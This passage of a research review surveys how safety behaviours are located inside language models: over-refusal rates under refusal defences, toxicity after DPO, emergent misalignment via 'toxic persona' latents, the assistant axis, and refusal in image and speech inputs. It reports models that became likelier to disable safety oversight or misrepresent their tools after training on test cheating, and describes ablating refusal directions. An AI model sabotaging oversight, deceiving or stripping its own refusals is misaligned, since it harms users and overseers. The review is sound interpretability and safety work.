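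The model's general ability hardly changed, but it refused 22 per cent of the harmless requests in three tests of over-refusal, up from 5 per cent. Without extra training on harmless requests, it refused 48 per cent.

Another approach makes use of the opening's strong influence on the rest of the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model begins every reply with a short assessment of what the user wants, followed by an explicit decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewards the correct decision. Because the rest of the reply follows from that decision, the method can work even if training applies only to the opening. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training.

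They tested the method on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. The average share of safe replies rose from 60 to 90 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46 to 93 per cent in Qwen3-8B. On their own, the instructions to assess and decide raised the shares to 66 and 72 per cent. Over-refusal increased here too, rising on one set of harmless requests from 10 to 20 per cent in Llama and from 7 to 26 per cent in Qwen.

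## Are other safety behaviours located in the same way as refusal?

Developers want safety training to produce other behaviours besides refusal, such as avoiding abusive language, giving sound advice and staying in the role of a helpful assistant. These behaviours can be compared with refusal on three points: whether a single direction controls the behaviour, whether that direction exists before safety training, and whether removing it leaves other abilities intact.

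### Toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how training reduces toxicity (insulting or obscene language) in GPT-2 medium. This small, older model continues text rather than acting as an assistant. They trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe's. Many of these neurons promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one such neuron's vector at the final layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

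The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make one in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, yet the weights of the toxic neurons hardly changed. After DPO, the residual stream pointed away from the directions that activated those neurons. When they made seven toxic neurons easier to activate, the score rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

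Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers caused the shift in the stream, even though most of these neurons' vectors moved in the opposite direction. This is possible because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 outputs a small negative number rather than zero. If a neuron outputs −0.1 and training moves its vector by −2 units in some direction, the stream moves by +0.2 units in that direction. Many such changes can add up to a large shift.

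Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the effect depends on the toxic neurons. They took four models before DPO and gave the 256 most toxic neurons in each the average activations they had after DPO. They then did the same for every MLP neuron that wrote less along the toxicity direction after DPO. The table shows the toxicity scores:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
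|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect, with the largest share in GPT-2. Patching the larger set came close to DPO's effect or exceeded it, but that set contains 52 to 58 per cent of all MLP neurons, so the result hardly narrows down where the effect is located. The set also excludes the neurons that DPO pushed towards toxicity, which may be why patching it sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did. Both papers find that DPO makes small changes almost everywhere, but they differ on how much of its effect passes through the toxic neurons.

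As with refusal, the models represented the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text before safety training. But the toxicity direction gives weaker control than the refusal direction. In all four of Yang and colleagues' models, subtracting it reduced toxicity less than DPO did. The effect on other abilities varied between models, with Llama becoming noticeably worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences and Mistral almost unaffected on that test.

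The toxicity direction may also control only wording. Both groups took it from the final layer, where it mostly makes swear words more likely, whereas Arditi and colleagues avoided the last layers when looking for a refusal direction.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with deliberate security flaws, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but presented as educational.

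*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from fine-tuning that only makes a model less likely to refuse. An emergently misaligned model can suggest something harmful that the user didn't ask for. In one example from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned to give incorrect advice on car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

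Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents by how much more active they became after harmful fine-tuning, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The most effective latent was usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

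Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. The increase in the latent's activity also separated every misaligned version from every aligned one. This increase was detectable when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers in the researchers' tests.

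Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Representing a character who gives bad advice makes the harmful training examples easier to predict, so fine-tuning strengthens that representation, and with it the rest of the character's behaviour. This does not seem to require safety training, because versions of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse also became misaligned. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on correct code, a model misaligned by insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time.

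In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one latent produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Subtracting a latent could reduce misalignment to about 1 per cent. Random latents had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the selected latents could induce misalignment, and subtracting the strongest ones in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it. This suggests that a misaligned model does not always depend on a latent that can cause misalignment.

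### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. They took a misaligned model's mean activations on misaligned answers and subtracted its mean activations on aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them more aligned. Vectors from models trained on different harmful datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which suggested a common direction for misalignment.

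*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this similarity depends on the training data. The datasets that gave similar directions all consisted of bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Format alone made a large difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with one from training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, but −0.12 when the researchers rewrote the same tastes as code.

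Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent. This was a single test in one model, but the result is hard to reconcile with a universal misalignment direction.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to questions whose activations were closer to the average activation of the harmful training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They measured this distance in the model before harmful fine-tuning, so it can help predict which questions will get misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning can predict its alignment scores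 afterwards, even when those activations come from the version that had only been pretrained.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found more in common between code and advice. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same replies twice, with the speaker described once as dangerously reckless and once as careful, and used the differences in activations to compute a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008. Differences in format could not affect the result because the text was the same under both descriptions. This may explain why code fits the pattern here but not in Li and colleagues' work.

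Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. However, removing it during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked harmful learning altogether rather than just preventing the behaviour from generalising.

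Only a little work has looked for the components involved. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on three kinds of bad advice. For each version, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers:

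| Training data | Unaltered | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the misalignment but don't account for all of it, and the search did not cover MLPs. The test used only nine questions. Its three advice datasets were already known to produce similar directions, so the results can't show whether a model trained on insecure code would depend on the same heads.

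Emergent misalignment is therefore like refusal in that one direction can often control it within a single model, and different versions of the behaviour have different directions. The evidence that the direction predates safety training is less direct, because Nadaf studied a model that had already been through post-training. It is also less clear how the direction affects other abilities, since these studies mostly checked whether answers remained coherent. The behaviour may also be less stable than refusal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that internal signals did not consistently predict when it would appear.

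### Character traits and the assistant role

Researchers have also looked for directions that represent a model's character. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Like the refusal direction, a persona vector is a difference in mean activations, but between replies that show a trait and replies that don't. Researchers can generate both sets of replies automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. Researchers have done this for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for the tendency to make up facts. They can also monitor activations along the vector to detect changes in character during fine-tuning.

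Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the role that a chat model plays by default. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded the average activation for each. The main difference between the characters was how closely they resembled the usual assistant. The researchers defined the assistant axis as

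axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(other characters)

Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often led to mystical or theatrical prose.

Steering models towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character. The models refused only slightly more often, and usually gave a harmless answer instead.

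Roles far from the assistant aren't necessarily harmful, however. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across many roles in Qwen, position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next turn. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the assistant role makes harmful traits possible rather than directly producing them.

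The researchers also developed a method called activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too far from the assistant:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 3, the formula raises an activation's component along the axis from 1 to 3, but leaves a component of 5 unchanged. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. The researchers used the same measures to choose the layers and τ, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

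The assistant axis seems to build on something already present before safety training. When Lu and colleagues added it to base models, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The axis is a broad measure of how closely a model keeps to its usual role, rather than an on–off control like the refusal direction. Traits such as sycophancy have their own vectors.

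### Honesty and restraint in long tasks

There is much less evidence about where honesty, restraint in long agentic tasks and similar behaviours are located. In one preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tests. The model gave no misaligned answers on their standard evaluation, but it became more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools a question required, and to disable safety oversight when this helped it reach a goal.

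Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it more likely to sabotage oversight, but not to be deceptive about tools. Adding the direction for a different latent, which was active on conversations where one character lied to another, made both more likely. A direction that controls general malice may therefore not control some kinds of dishonesty. The experiment only added these directions, so it doesn't show whether a model's normal honesty depends on them.

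Work on truthfulness provides little more evidence. Wang and Veitch's results cast doubt on whether truthfulness is located in the attention heads chosen in that work. Finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones also doesn't show where honesty is located, because a model can represent a statement as false and still output it as true.

The methods researchers have used to study refusal are harder to apply to restraint. They work best on behaviour that is easy to score, and on pairs of runs that differ only in that behaviour. A refusal usually appears in the first few words of a reply, but an agent may exceed its instructions only after hours of work, for reasons that depend on what it found along the way. Even Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and none of their three models used written reasoning.

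## Does refusal learned from text work on images?

Most vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, get their refusal behaviour from a language backbone that learned it from text. This behaviour carries over only partly to images. Current models usually refuse a harmful request that the user types out, whatever image comes with it, but they refuse less often when only the image reveals the danger.

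### Separating the picture from the words

Many safety tests pair a harmful picture with a harmful question, so a refusal doesn't show which of the two caused it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* separates them by combining 472 harmful aims with three kinds of text and eight image conditions. The text was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions included no image, a blank image, an ordinary photo, a picture of the harmful subject, and an image of the harmful request in writing. The researchers gave about 11,300 combinations to each of ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows refusal rates as percentages:

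| Text | Image | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 93 | 79–100 |
| Harmful request | Harmful picture | 91 | 68–100 |
| Unrelated harmless question | Ordinary photo | 14 | 2–37 |
| Unrelated harmless question | Harmful picture | 18 | 4–42 |
| Neutral instruction | Harmful picture | 65 | 10–93 |
| Neutral instruction | Harmful request in writing | 88 | 62–100 |

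When the typed request was harmful, adding a harmful picture made little difference on average. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only aims that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text.

The harmless questions had nothing to do with the picture, so answering them was usually the right response. This weakens the researchers' use of the low refusal rates for these questions as evidence that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusal. Ordinary photos raised refusals almost as much as harmful ones did, which suggests that many of these refusals came from the mismatch between picture and question.

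The neutral instruction is a better test because the picture determines what the user is asking for. The models refused about two-thirds of these requests, and more when the image contained the request in writing. The researchers suggest that reading the words activates the model's text safeguards. However, a picture may only hint at what the user wants, so some of the gap may arise because the written requests were clearer.

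### Removing the text neurons

The researchers then searched each backbone for neurons that lowered refusal when ablated, using harmful text in one search and harmful images in another. They repeated each search to find backup neurons. They confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model for text and at most 9 for images.

Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusal of harmful pictures paired with the neutral instruction by 20 points. Ablating the image neurons barely changed refusal of typed requests. Its effect on refusal of the picture requests ranged from a drop of 7 points to a rise of 24.

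The text neurons are clearly the more important set, but the result also suggests that refusal relies on partly the same mechanism for text and images. The researchers found these neurons using text alone, yet ablating them removed almost a third of the refusals that depended on a picture. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the ablation lowered refusal by 15 points for pictures and 11 for typed requests. In Gemma 4 31B, it lowered refusal by about 26 points for both.

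The comparison between the two sets is uneven because ablating 92 text neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B is a much larger change than ablating its 3 image neurons. Ablating the image neurons lowered refusal by a median of 17 points on pictures like those used to find them, but the effect mostly vanished on other pictures. More than 80 per cent of the harmful images in the search came from one collection, so these neurons may have responded to features peculiar to it.

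Some of the apparent loss of refusals was also only a change in wording. In the two Qwen3.5 models, refusals of typed requests fell only about a tenth as much when GPT-4o judged the responses as when keyword matching did. Ablation had mostly removed stock phrases from these models' responses, and the models still withheld harmful content.

A model can refuse harmful images even if a search finds few image neurons. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90 per cent of the harmful pictures in the search, but no single neuron passed the test. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking also had no confirmed image neurons, but it refused only about 6 per cent of the pictures, so there was little refusal to locate. The imbalance between text and image neurons appeared both in models with an attached image encoder and in models released as natively multimodal, so attaching vision late can't be the whole explanation.

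### Five directions or fifty?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* also concludes that text safety occupies about 5 directions in activation space, while visual safety needs at least 50. The researchers found the directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs at one layer, removed increasing numbers of them, and counted refusal phrases. They also removed equal numbers of random directions. These are the changes in refusal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points:

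| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Images | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect of removing text directions levels off after five, but it is very small. Removing 100 of them lowered refusal by only 4 points more than removing random directions did. Because nearly all refusals remain, this result can't show how many directions they occupy.

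The effect on images is much larger, but most of its growth also appears in the random control. With that control subtracted, one direction lowered refusal by 25 points and fifty lowered it by 28. On these figures, a single direction accounts for most of the measurable effect, which contradicts the claim that at least fifty are necessary.

The image effect also grew in three other models, but the researchers ran the random control only on Qwen2.5-VL. The best evidence that refusal depends on a small number of text directions comes from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where removing five directions lowered refusal by 48 points and removing fifty lowered it by 52. That model refused image requests too rarely to allow a comparison.

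The researchers made all these interventions in the language backbone and did not examine the image encoder or the projector. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a widely spread safety signal from the general complexity of visual information.

### A text direction that works on images

The refusal direction provides stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. D'Incà and colleagues computed it from text alone, then amplified the part of each activation that already lay along it while three models were asked to caption safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. But it also made them refuse safe pictures too often, and at layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, the model refused to caption 96.4 per cent of them.

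This happened because images in general push activations along the refusal direction. To correct for this, the researchers ran the models on randomly coloured images, which contain no meaningful subject. They averaged the resulting activations at the chosen layer and subtracted the average from the activation for each new input:

centred activation = activation − mean(coloured images)

Suppose coloured images have an average component of 6 along the refusal direction, a safe photo has 5, and an unsafe photo has 8. Both photos have positive components, so amplifying them pushes both towards refusal. Centring subtracts the average, which leaves −1 for the safe photo and 2 for the unsafe one, so their signs now distinguish them.

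The researchers built this step into a method called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). MARS adds a push towards refusal at one layer while the model produces the first token of its reply, but only if the centred component is positive. The distance to the average activation for refused or accepted text, whichever is nearer, sets the size of the push. The method chooses the layer using only text and the coloured images, so it needs no unsafe pictures.

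The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused before and after MARS. The picture tests asked for captions, and the video test paired unsafe videos with harmless text:

| Model | Safe pictures | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | Not tested |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 28.8 → 69.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
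| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 26.2 → 78.2 |

Centring was essential, because without it Molmo2 refused 99.2 per cent of the safe pictures and 97.1 per cent of the unsafe ones. After centring, the same text direction distinguished the two groups fairly well. Scores on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, stayed almost the same in four models but fell from 50.8 to 38.2 per cent in Qwen3.5.

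These results show that activations for unsafe pictures contain a signal along a direction learned from text. They don't show that the unaltered models use this signal, and the low refusal rates before steering suggest it often has little effect. The picture test is also an imperfect measure of safety, because describing an unsafe picture isn't always harmful.

The neuron results are compatible with a shared direction. Many neurons could each contribute a small part of an image's signal along that direction, in which case ablating any one of them would have little effect, even though steering along the direction changes the model's behaviour.

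### Do images make harmful requests look safe?

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) had reached the apparently opposite conclusion that adding an image moves activations towards "safe". They studied two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and compared each request containing an image with a version that replaced the image with a caption.

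Probes on the middle layers separated safe from unsafe requests with about 90 per cent accuracy when the requests contained captions, but only about 65 per cent when they contained images. A probe trained on the requests with captions labelled about 70 per cent of the unsafe requests with images as safe.

The researchers then measured the shift that the image caused:

shift = mean(requests with images) − mean(requests with captions)

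They compared it with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The two had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those the models refused. Even blank images moved activations somewhat towards "safe", so the effect did not depend entirely on what the picture showed.

To correct this, Zou and colleagues removed the part of the shift that lay along the safety direction and kept the rest, which carries information about the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 69.3 to 39.7 per cent when the harmful content appeared as writing in an image, and from 45.4 to 38.0 per cent with generated pictures. The rate for typed requests was 49.2 per cent, so generated pictures had not made the model less safe than text even before the correction. The comparison with captions is also weak, because a caption both removes the image and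 puts the danger into words.

The conflict with D'Incà and colleagues may arise partly from different reference points. D'Incà and colleagues measured alignment with the refusal direction itself, while Zou and colleagues measured movement relative to captioned requests. Suppose harmful captioned requests have a component of 10 along the refusal direction, harmless ones have 4, and image requests have 6. The image requests point towards refusal, because 6 is positive, but they also fall on the harmless side of 7, the midpoint between the two captioned groups. The two teams also studied different models.

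The effect of an image on refusal varies between models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, adding a blank image to a typed harmful request lowered refusal from 91 to 85 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but raised it from 86 to 96 per cent in Qwen3-VL-2B. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that at the last input token, the signal along the refusal direction had already moved the same way as refusal in three of five models. In the other two, refusal changed but this signal did not, so a shift along the refusal direction can't explain the change in every model.

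The correction has also produced mixed results in newer models. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. On images containing written harmful requests, harmful answers fell from 28.6 to 22.8 per cent. On one dataset where text and image were harmful only in combination, harmful answers rose from 56.7 to 86.5 per cent. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for direction-based defences in general. In 13 of its 15 tests, the increase in refusal was specific to the chosen direction, although only 11 passed after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

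### The image encoder

The encoder can affect refusal even when the picture is harmless. LLaVA-1.5 normally passes its backbone the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) tested the model with the output of other encoder layers instead, pairing harmful typed requests with harmless pictures.

On 100 combinations of request and picture, harmful answers averaged 75 per cent for the first eight encoder layers, 70 per cent for the middle eight and 49 per cent for the last eight. But a reward model, which scores replies by human preference, gave replies from the early layers the highest average score. The researchers explain that some of those replies agreed to help but gave no instructions, so a yes-or-no judge counted them as unsafe while the reward model penalised them less.

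The harmful request was in the text, which the researchers had not altered, so this doesn't mean that refusal is located in the last encoder layers. They suggest that the backbone received image vectors unlike those it was trained on, and that its safety training did not extend to them. After they trained the backbone on vectors from the other layers, the three rates fell to 45, 48 and 21 per cent. The experiment shows that unfamiliar image vectors can interfere with refusal of a typed request, but it doesn't show whether the backbone recognises harm in a picture.

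### When only the picture reveals the danger

Xiao and colleagues studied requests whose text sounds harmless. In one example, a user asks how to swap the parts of "this mechanical item", and the image shows a firearm. In other cases, the image is harmless too, and the risk comes only from combining the two. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3 per cent of the time when the danger was in the text and 53.3 per cent when it was in the image.

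The researchers read 200 of the model's unsafe replies. In 37 per cent, the model showed no sign of noticing the dangerous element. In the other 63 per cent, it addressed that element but did not treat it as a safety concern. In the firearm example, the model identified the gun and gave general advice on changing its parts.

They also compared the model's attention to dangerous words and to dangerous parts of an image. In the layers where steering most strongly raised refusal, dangerous words received 16 per cent of the attention to text, while dangerous image tokens received 3 per cent of the attention to the image. These shares are hard to compare because an image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so each image token tends to receive a smaller share. Tokens that receive more attention also don't necessarily have more effect on the reply.

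Steering provided more direct evidence. The researchers subtracted the model's average activation on image requests it had failed to refuse from its average on harmful text it had refused. Adding this difference to the model's activations on those image requests made refusal more likely. At most layers, it also moved harmless requests towards refusal. But at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, the effect was much stronger on the risky requests. Both layers come before those where steering had the strongest effect on refusal, so adding the difference may strengthen a response to danger rather than simply produce a refusal.

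Xiao and colleagues refined this vector by training it on 300 image requests from a collection called VLSBench and 217 harmless ones, without changing the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies before and after they added the refined vector:

| Test | Source of the danger | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | Image | 34.1 → 1.5 | 69.4 → 3.0 |
| HoliSafe | Image | 92.5 → 64.5 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
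| SIUO | Combination of text and image | 46.7 → 19.8 | 68.9 → 23.4 |
| HoliSafe | Combination of text and image | 56.7 → 19.4 | 82.2 → 21.6 |

The largest improvement was on VLSBench, the source of the training examples. On HoliSafe requests with a dangerous image, both models still gave unsafe replies almost two-thirds of the time. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38 to 70 per cent, so more refusals alone don't explain the improvement there.

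A signal derived partly from text can therefore help a model respond safely to images. But this is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than MARS provides, because the researchers used failed image requests to both compute and refine the vector.

### Does training on text alone protect images?

In 2024, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether text alone could make vision-language models safer. They used unlearning, which trains a model to make unwanted outputs less likely. Training minimised

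loss = −0.5 × loss on harmful replies + loss on refusals + change on ordinary prompts

The minus sign makes harmful replies less likely. The other terms make refusals more likely and keep answers to ordinary prompts close to the original. The researchers changed only the backbone, not the image encoder or projector.

They compared this with three kinds of training on images and text together. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard judged harmful on two tests that combined text and images:

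| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, narrow image set | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Supervised, narrow image set | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Supervised, varied image set | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning did best on both tests and left accuracy on questions about images almost unchanged. It had similar effects in LLaVA-1.6-7B. But the narrow image set contained only pictures of written requests, while the text data covered many kinds of harm. Supervised training on the varied image set did almost as well as text-only unlearning, so the range of harms in the data seems to matter more than whether they include images. Chakraborty and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

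The tests may favour training on text. If the text of a request asks how to hide the object in the picture from airport security, a model can refuse without looking at the picture. *VLSBench* (2024) calls this visual leakage and introduces a set of test requests whose text doesn't reveal the danger. It also retested text-only unlearning and found that text training is enough when the words reveal the danger, but training with images works better when they don't.

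Text-only refusal training can also leave a model able to produce images of a forbidden subject. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained image-generating models to refuse text requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The models refused 89 per cent of requests that named feet but only 24 per cent of those that used a rare expression for them, and they could still draw feet. The training had mainly linked refusal to particular words. The experiment tested images that models produce, not images they receive, so it is only indirect evidence that refusal learned from text may fail on image inputs.

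### Which step fails?

To refuse a request, a model must encode it, recognise it as harmful, shift towards refusing, and put the refusal into words. Images can disrupt more than one of these steps.

Some failures begin with encoding. The clearest candidates are the 37 per cent of unsafe replies in which Qwen3-VL-8B ignored the dangerous element, although a model may register something without mentioning it. Poor encoding can also make a model look safe. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) compared models on multi-image tasks and found that those that understood the request better tended to give more harmful answers. Some models had seemed safe because they didn't understand what the user wanted.

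The low probe accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 suggests that the models failed to recognise unsafe image requests, since their activations were similar for safe and unsafe ones. The failure could also begin earlier, if the image encoder did not pass on the detail that made a picture dangerous.

MARS gives the best evidence for a failure to trigger refusal. Unaltered Qwen3-VL refused only 14 per cent of unsafe pictures, although its centred activations contained a signal that could separate many of them from safe ones. The 63 per cent of unsafe replies that dealt with the danger are harder to classify. The model had encoded the object, but it's unclear from the replies whether it missed the risk or recognised it and answered anyway.

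Researchers could separate these cases by running several tests on the same failed requests. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) scores recognition and refusal separately, which distinguishes a model that mentions the hazard but helps anyway from one that refuses without showing that it recognised the hazard. But this test still relies on what the model writes.

Researchers could test encoding by corrupting the picture and checking whether the model's predictions change. Gupta and Chakraborty did this in *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) with models told not to answer when uncertain. The models still used information from the picture when they declined. The questions were harmless, but the same test would work for harmful ones.

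Testing whether a model recognises a dangerous detail in a picture would require pairs of pictures that differ only in that detail, with the same neutral text. If a harmfulness direction learned from text separated the dangerous pictures from their harmless counterparts after centring, that would show that the model represents the difference. The reply-inversion test could then show whether steering along that direction changes how the model judges a picture.

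Activation patching could test the link to refusal. Researchers would take each image request the model failed to refuse, write it out in words, and run the model on the written version. They would then copy the activations from the end of the written request into the run with the image. If the model then refused, the original failure probably lay in encoding or recognition. If it still answered, the image was probably interfering with a later step.

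## Does refusal hold for speech and for other languages?

Speech reaches a model's language backbone through an encoder, as images do, whereas text in another language arrives as ordinary tokens. In both cases, refusal seems to depend largely on the same direction in the model's activations as for typed English. Models still refuse less reliably when a request is spoken or in another language, and researchers disagree about which step fails.

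### Removing the refusal direction from speech models

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether refusal of spoken requests depends on the speech components or on the backbone. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, such as writing malware and containing it, and converted both to synthetic speech. They tested five models with backbones from three families.

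At several points in each model, they computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless speech. They then removed that direction at that point alone, whereas Arditi and colleagues had removed one direction at every layer. They measured the effect on the first-token margin, using kinds of harm that had not helped to define the direction. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers:

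| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The margin averaged 6.85 before ablation, so the change at layer 16 erased the model's preference for refusing. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02.

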